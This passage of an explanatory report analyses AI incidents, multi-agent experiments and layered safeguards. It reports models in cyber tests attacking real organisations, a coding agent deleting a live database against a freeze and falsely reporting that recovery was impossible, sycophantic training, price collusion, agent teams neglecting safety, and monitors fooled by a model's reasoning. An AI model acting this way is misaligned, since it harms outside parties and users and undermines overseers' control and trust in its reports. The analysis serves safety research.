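Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help produce about 250 specific scenarios. These proved too detailed to use, so they had a second copy of the model group them into 35 general types. They warn that this may have influenced which possibilities they considered.

They chose not to rank the results. Ranking would require data on how often each problem occurs and how much damage it does, and they thought guesses based on public documents would look more precise than they were. They left the ranking to companies that can consult their own incident histories.

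Mylius suggests a partial solution. STPA links each unsafe command to hazards and losses, so a company can start with the loss it most wants to avoid. This works only if the links separate important problems from minor ones. In Carlucci and colleagues' table, 18 of the 22 unsafe commands link to the same hazard, a mismatch between the model and its safeguards. One of the 18 is an engineer giving instructions to an agent that is already working normally. A company that prioritized that hazard would still have most of the list to deal with.

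The expense is easier to estimate. The external review took about four person-months, and the Google pilot took two part-time engineers five months. Mylius thinks that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. These are small costs for a large AI company, but the analysis would need updating whenever the model or its safeguards changed, and fixing the problems it found might cost far more.

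None of these studies reports that a hazard it identified in an AI system later caused harm. Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against other research and with experts, which helps show the hazards are plausible. Carlucci and colleagues say confirming theirs was outside the scope of their work.

Some of the findings would be much easier to confirm than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published the name or role of the person who can pause its coding agent, and an employee could find out who that is with one email. Checking whether several safeguards are drifting in the same direction would take months of records on exceptions, alerts and reviews, which only the company has.

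## Which real AI incidents came from several parts acting together?

Real incidents approach the same problem from the other direction, because the harm has already occurred and investigators can ask which parts contributed to it. Three cases are useful here: security tests in which AI models attacked real organisations, a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and a coding agent that deleted a live database. The same three questions apply to each:

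1. Did any single part depart from its specification, meaning what its designers required of it?
2. Would repairing one part alone have prevented the harm?
3. Where would a component-layer map, which files each intervention under one part or layer, put the cause?

An incident came from a pure interaction hazard if every part met its specification and harm still followed. It is mixed if a part departed from its specification but the harm also required something else.

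### Security tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. In one common test, called capture the flag, the model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran some of these tests in environments built by the security company Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

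Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. A fourth came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes all four:

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in its simulated target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked the company in four separate runs.
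- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into another organisation's system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside system.

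At least two parts departed from their specifications. The environment should have been sealed, and the models should not have attacked outsiders. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence to suit continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they pursued the task recklessly.

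In one experiment behind this change of view, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

The prompt is harder to classify. It said what Anthropic intended, but its statement about the internet was false, and it did not say which systems were off limits.

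Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as planned would alone have prevented all of the incidents. To see what else might have prevented them, its researchers replayed the transcripts from chosen points, changed one detail, and counted how often the model continued.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | It carried on about as often as before |
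| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the test's limits just before the next action | It stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | It engaged the company's systems in 67%, against 69% with no change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | It engaged them in 23%, mostly just reading |
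| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | It stopped in every replay |
| Research model | Gave it permission to quit if the environment failed | It quit within four turns in every replay that began when its target went down |

Several measures outside the model could therefore have made a large difference, though the effective ones differed between models. Extra evidence that the company was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, which had already identified it as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 did respond to being told that it lacked permission.

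These replays began partway through a run, with another model simulating the responses of outside systems, so they can't show how well a rule in the original prompt would have worked. The reminder's effect on Mythos 5 faded within three turns, and the real runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of actions, so a single sentence at the start might have had little effect by the end.

Better training would also have helped, though perhaps not enough. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The research model had stopped its attack once it recognised a real company, which Anthropic treated as an encouraging sign in its July account. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

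A separate set of tests helps to distinguish the two causes because the testers provided the internet connection deliberately. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models internet access so that they could download tools, and told them which networks they could attack. The institute still found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can therefore behave this way even when testers know about the internet connection. The prompt may have contributed here too, since it did not explain how the models could use the internet.

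Decisions within Anthropic affected both the environment and the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its expanded monitoring had missed tests run by third parties. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and one without. It chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and its safety results were only slightly worse. It now considers removing those exercises a mistake.

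The model's reasoning could also weaken a safeguard. Anthropic later tested whether a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated the model's written claim that the environment was simulated as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. Studying the model's bias and the monitor's reliance on the model's reasoning separately would not have revealed this weakness.

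Other companies had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed one to Fortune (2026). Google said a Gemini model had accessed three websites and stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

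OpenAI first attributed GPT‑4o's sycophancy to the company's focus on short-term feedback from users, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described a combination of changes.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. It often tests small adjustments to this process separately, then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

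To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal takes five points off a flattering answer and each of three changes adds two. The answer still loses three points overall with one change and one point with two, but it gains a point with all three, and training starts to favour flattery. Someone who tested each change separately would see only negative totals.

But OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described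 as the wrong call.

Whether any part departed from its specification depends on what counts as a part. If the finished model counts, it did, because sycophancy goes against OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. But no part of the training and review process had clearly failed. The training changes had looked useful, the tests measured what they were built to measure, and the testers reported their doubts. Launching was a misjudgement, but no rule required OpenAI to wait.

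It is also uncertain whether removing one change would have prevented the problem, because neither account reports OpenAI retraining the model without each change in turn. The thumbs-up signal may have been enough to cause the harm by itself, in which case the first explanation was nearly right. A sycophancy test that could block a launch would probably have caught the problem, and a rule giving more weight to testers' doubts might have too. OpenAI promised both after the episode.

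Stopping the harm was simpler. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Replacing the model fixed the problem, even though a combination of changes had caused it.

The way people used ChatGPT affected how serious the fault was. Flattery about a poem is mostly a nuisance, but encouraging someone to make an impulsive decision can be dangerous. OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

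### A coding agent that deleted a live database

Replit is an online service where people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with it and posting about the experience. He told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried Replit's restore function and it worked.

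Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and a reply by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, so there is less evidence than for the other two incidents. Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, and Masad said the company was working on a mode that would let the agent discuss plans without changing code.

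The agent did not follow its instructions, but the platform's permissions worked as designed. They allowed an agent that was building and testing software to change live data. Lemkin had stated the freeze only in a conversation, and no software enforced it.

Separating the test and live databases would have prevented this loss even if the agent had still disobeyed the freeze, because it would have wiped only a test copy. An agent that always obeyed would also have prevented the loss, but nobody could guarantee perfect obedience, whereas Replit could separate the databases with ordinary software. Separation doesn't protect live records that an agent has to update as part of its job, so such an agent may also need an approval step for destructive commands.

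The backup limited the damage, but it nearly went unused. Lemkin relied on the agent for information about the state of the database, and the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. In STAMP's terms, the same component had carried out the harmful command and supplied false feedback about the result. An operator who trusted that feedback might not have tried the backup, which worked.

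Replit sells its service partly to people who are not engineers, and Lemkin had given a clear instruction. An experienced engineer might prudently have kept a separate copy of the data or denied a new tool access to it, but treating the deletion as operator error would leave the same permissions in place for the next customer.

An incident at Meta also involved people, an agent and access rights. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent made a mistake, and what happened to its answer afterwards exposed sensitive user data to people without authorisation. Landymore, writing in Futurism, attributes the exposure to both AI error and miscommunication.

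### Which row would contain the cause?

A component-layer map has more than one plausible place for each incident.

| Incident | Model | Technical system | People and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude security tests | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Open internet connection; no stated limits in the prompt; a broken command for ending one task | Little monitoring of outside tests; choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 |
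| GPT-4o update | Training that favoured flattery | User memory, which sometimes made sycophancy worse | No launch test for sycophancy; decision to release despite testers' doubts |
| Replit deletion | Failure to follow the freeze; false report about recovery | Write access to live data; a freeze that no software enforced | A product sold without separate databases; an operator who relied on the agent's reports |

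In both the Claude and Replit incidents, a model behaved badly and something outside it allowed that behaviour to cause harm. An investigator looking for a single cause could find one in either the model or its surroundings, and could show that fixing it would probably have prevented the incident.

The GPT-4o update is the closest of the three to a pure interaction hazard, if OpenAI's early assessment is correct and the individual training changes count as parts. It is also the easiest to classify, because the changes combined during training to produce a faulty model, so it reasonably fits under "model training". Interactions can therefore happen entirely within a model. A map with one row for training would include this incident but would not prompt anyone to ask how the training changes affected one another.

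### How blame moves after an incident

Two AI-generated entries in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents assign blame differently for the same event at Meta. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) attributes it to a "misconfigured AI model", while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular. A researcher counting incidents by cause would get different totals depending on which entry they used.

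The companies involved also had reasons to prefer some explanations. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts that its staff didn't notice that a fictional company's name matched a real domain. It also says the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model, partly because the real site was easy to break into. That is a reasonable point about the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why they were willing to attack the site, which was Anthropic's main concern in September.

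Irregular and Anthropic also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions named the target and gave its internal addresses, so they did not tell the models to attack a real domain. Anthropic says the prompts never stated which systems were in scope. Both may be accurate, since a prompt can tell a model where to find its target without forbidding it to look elsewhere. Irregular's account puts more emphasis on the model's departure from its instructions, while Anthropic's emphasizes the missing limit.

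Outsiders also shifted the blame. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the Claude incidents to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four independent model failures. One supplier built all four tests, which supports part of that view, but the shared supplier doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued when researchers added evidence that its surroundings were real. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* noted that some people first suspected a change to GPT-4o's system prompt. OpenAI later pointed to user feedback, and then to the combination of changes.

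An explanation that involves several parts can be correct and still help everyone avoid responsibility. One safeguard is to ask which repairs would address each proposed cause. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: staff had overlooked it, the domain was too obscure to find, or someone might have registered it after the test was designed. Woodward thinks Irregular's proposal to keep rechecking its fictional names would directly address only the third. He also criticises the lack of dates, named owners for the repairs, and criteria outsiders could use to check them.

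Anthropic says it approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to make sure the repairs get made, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic or Irregular owes the organisations whose systems the models entered.

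## What do experiments show when models, or people and models, are combined?

In an experiment, researchers can measure each part alone, then combine the parts and measure again, whereas investigators of an incident have to reconstruct how much each part contributed. But if the tests of the parts alone are weak, a fault that was already in one part can look like a product of the combination.

### A shared bias that single agents did not show

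In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 AI agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

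The researchers measured the agents alone by looking at their first choices, made before the agents had any record to draw on. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no detectable preference among the ten letters. Their groups still settled on a single letter, and some letters won much more often than others. When the list had only two letters, all four models in the study began without a preference, but their groups came to favour one letter.

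The bias came from how agents responded to their records. After two failed rounds, one agent chose the letter M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped M and Q throughout the record, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent on a variety of records would therefore have revealed the source of the bias, which a test of first choices missed.

Better tests of single agents can't always solve the problem, because the unsafe groups in the proof by Franco and Gershenson include agents that are each safe on every possible input. The proof doesn't show how common such groups are.

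Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may have recognised the naming game from their training data and reproduced its known result. Flint Ashery's group replies in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the dynamics differ between models and can still be studied. Memory of the game could explain why the groups reached agreement, but it explains less well which letters won, because the favourites varied from model to model. A preference for a letter is harmless, so the experiment provides evidence about how a shared bias can form but little about how much damage one might do.

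### Pricing agents and high prices

Higher prices harm buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They chose GPT-4 because it had priced well for a firm with no competitor. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

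The agents settled above the competitive price, the level at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. With one set of instructions, their combined profit came close to what a monopolist would earn. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

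Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied which agents were in the market. Their agents, which ran on DeepSeek-R1, came within 5% of the correct price both as a monopolist and in a one-off contest. The researchers then had the agents compete repeatedly. "Patient" agents had instructions to value future profits, while "short-sighted" agents considered only the current period.

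| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A high price doesn't prove that the agents are responding to each other, because two agents that are both bad at pricing could charge too much while ignoring each other. In a cartel, a seller that undercuts the others can expect them to retaliate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested for retaliation by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and comparing its rival's next price in the copy with the rival's price in the original market.

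A small Qwen model charged far more than a monopolist would and did not react to the price cut. Its high prices were a fault of the model that a test of one agent could have found. Tran and Yu tested nine models in the pricing game without further training. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, lowering its own price about as much as its rival had, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

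Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should look at prices, since buyers pay more whatever the agents' reasons. This is a fair test of harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. A firm can replace an agent that misreads its market, while stopping a cartel might require changing what sellers can see about each other. Reading the agents' written reasoning may not reveal the cause. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, studied nine models and concluded that monitoring this reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

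### Well-behaved agents that fail as a team

Agents can produce results nobody asked for even when, unlike rival sellers, they share a goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent with teams of agents running on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were consulting proposals based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies, such as one over discriminatory lending.

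Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 out of 1 for ethics, and the teams' proposals 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap in an AI grader's scores. In the transcripts, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections tended not to consider ethics, and when agents raised concerns, other agents stopped emailing them.

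With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared for the consulting proposals and one of two software tasks but stayed the same for the other software task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's models, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even by itself.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used the two software tasks to look for causes. In one, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

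A single agent wrote the whole program. In the team version, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The other task was a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

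| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news recommender. A developer who had tested its teams only on the news recommender would have had little warning of the sepsis result.

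Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers only observed them. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only about 16% of the gap, and even that could have been chance.

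Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it. Carlucci and colleagues often couldn't find a named owner of this kind in AI companies' public documents.

Some of the gap may come from the instructions rather than the team. A coder asked to write one module receives a different request from an agent asked to build the whole program. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) found that changing the framing alone can make a model more willing to comply with a harmful request. Giving a single agent the eight narrow tasks one after another could separate the two explanations. If its program were as unsafe as the team's, the problem would be dividing the work, however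 many agents did it.

Srinivasan and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself.

### People working with AI

Researchers can compare a human-AI pair with the person alone or with whichever of the two does better alone, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 and worse than the better partner alone by 0.23, measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

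*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that a person and an AI working together outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that such pairs showed losses when making decisions and gains when creating content, and that studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

The newer evidence is less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone but 0.35 below the better partner, which would be 3.5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other differences between the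 experiments.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies, so most of the AI in them is probably older than what people use now.

A company that gives its reviewers an AI assistant will probably see their work improve, and may not notice that the AI would have done better alone. It may still have reason to keep the reviewers, either to take responsibility for a decision or to catch a rare disaster that hardly affects an average score.

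### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

A person and a model together can do worse than the better of the two alone because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

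Code review is particularly relevant to the coding agent. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with help from AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention elsewhere. Carlucci and colleagues expected an agent's own explanations to affect reviewers in a similar way.

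*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A company could ask engineers to read a change and note their concerns before seeing the agent's explanation, although this would take longer. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

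### Agents that belong to different organisations

All the teams and pairs described so far could, in principle, answer to one company. The competing sellers could not, and an Australian government report deals with this situation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments into three tiers by the rules that bind the agents:

- One organisation governs every agent.
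- Several organisations use a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

Each successive tier adds new ways to fail and puts more of the remedies outside any one organisation's control. In a marketplace, for instance, the participants' incentives may conflict. A company can also move to another tier without noticing. If it builds an agent to help human customers and a customer sends their own agent, the system now includes an agent the company doesn't control.

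Reid and colleagues argue that some failures can't be divided up among individual agents, so organisations have to govern the whole group. They call the resulting weakness in testing the "single-agent evaluation gap". But they also give reasons to keep improving individual agents, citing a study by Barrak in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A more reliable first agent would prevent many of those failures.

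Their report is mainly an analysis of published research, with some consultation of companies, and it contains no new experiments.

### How closely do laboratory groups resemble real ones?

Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents by design. Customer-service systems often had one agent active at a time, which passed on the full context when it handed over a case. This makes misunderstandings less likely than in a nine-agent team. Some coding tools were an exception, because they already started worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel, much as the manager did in the sepsis experiment.

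Real markets are also more varied than most experiments. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that experiments with two identical patient agents may overstate the danger in a market where sellers use different software or have different data. But three identical agents raised prices even more than two, so a larger group isn't always safer. The team experiments are artificial in another way, because the researchers chose goals that conflict. This makes differences in judgement easy to see, but it may exaggerate how often they would matter in ordinary work.

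### Would it be enough to test the combination?

For a team inside one company, testing the combination might solve much of the problem. A developer could run the sepsis program on patient records before using it and see that it missed too many cases. This wouldn't require redrawing any map of safety work, and an existing map could gain a row for tests of agent teams.

The company would still have to choose which teams to test. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, before anyone varies the instructions, the tools or who reports to whom. Results on one task may not carry over to another, as Mythos Preview's did not, and a new model can close a gap or open one. To choose sensibly, testers need to know which agents and people will work together, what each is responsible for and what information passes between them. They can get this from a control structure, but not from a list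 of components.

Competing sellers cannot test their agents together, because neither has the other's agent. A marketplace or a regulator could run this test, but only if both firms handed over working copies of their agents and their private instructions.

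## Can separate layers of protection be added up?

Companies combine protections as well as agents, and many maps of safety work encourage this. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, arranges safeguards in four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after release, and the resilience of society. It draws the layers as slices of Swiss cheese and says that layering flawed measures can give much stronger protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers without stating how much protection each one adds. That amount depends on how often the layers fail on the same cases.

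### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose the coding agent's output filter misses 10% of dangerous changes, and the engineer who reviews the code misses 5%. If they miss changes independently, the share that gets past both is:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Now suppose that one condition defeats both of them in 2% of cases. For instance, a dangerous line might sit in a long machine-generated file that the filter skips and the review page hides by default. Engineers call such a condition a common cause. If the filter and the engineer still miss 10% and 5% of the remaining cases independently, the share that gets past both is:

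0.02 + (0.98 × 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

That is five times as many dangerous changes. The company could easily overlook the problem if it tested each protection separately. It would find that the filter misses 11.8% of all dangerous changes and the engineer misses 6.9%, and multiplying those figures gives an estimate that both miss only 0.8%.

The general formula works whether or not the layers are independent:

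P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

In this example the last term is 21%, because the engineer misses that share of the changes that get past the filter. To measure it, the company has to test both protections on the same cases.

The error from assuming that layers fail independently can grow with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if the techniques always fail together. A common cause can also be organisational. For example, pressure to get more done can loosen several of a company's controls at once.

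Two checks can even fail together without sharing any fault, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 10% of dangerous changes are hard to spot, and each check misses 80% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest. Each check then misses 9.8% overall. Multiplying the two rates would suggest that about 1% of dangerous changes get past both checks, but the actual figure is 6.4%, nearly all of them hard cases.

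### Checks on an agent's actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for software that checks an AI agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that the checks should block. One check used 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
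|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each judge missed about half of the actions that the other missed. The rules were less accurate than either judge, but combining a judge with the rules worked better than combining the two judges, because the rules missed different actions than the judges did. Using judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

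Yang also compared ways to extend an existing set of checks. Three Claude models used as judges all failed to stop the same 32 of the 560 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge stopped 13 of those, while adding the fixed rules instead stopped 28. Making one layer more accurate did not always improve the combined protection. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate by 20%, but caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges.

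Yang estimates that hard cases account for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. Knight and Leveson had studied a similar problem long before AI judges existed. As Yang notes, they tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and found that they do not.

The results for the fixed rules have several limits. Yang detected no link between the rules' failures and the judges', but could not establish that they were independent. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar subjects, which they were not designed to cover. Another research team had collected risky commands, most of which got past every check. On those commands, the rules' and judges' failures were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Nobody in these tests was trying to defeat the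 checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them.

The value of a layer can also depend on people outside the software. GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 of the 560 actions. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The lower figure is right only if someone answers the requests and stops the actions.

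Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against an attacker trying to get harmful answers out of a model. The safeguards' failures overlapped, largely because some kinds of harmful answer were easier to obtain than others. The safeguard that worked best against one method of attack did much worse against another, so the overlap measured with one kind of attacker may not hold for another.

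### Models that check other models

Companies often ask one model to check another's work, and the check is weaker if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

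When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. Better models still make fewer errors in total. But if a company replaces both its agent and its AI reviewer with stronger models, the reviewer may catch a smaller share of the agent's remaining mistakes.

Voting among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same answer and could outvote it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study of programs written by 12 models, in which a vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their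 errors had been independent.

Language models also make correlated errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces the variance of the error by about 15% if their errors correlate at 0.77, and by about 53% if they correlate at 0.2.

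### A penalty that hid what it was meant to stop

These calculations assume that adding or changing one layer doesn't change the others. Shah and colleagues warned that training a model on its monitor's verdicts could break this assumption, and Google has since described a similar case that happened by accident.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of a shortcut, such as rigging a test instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

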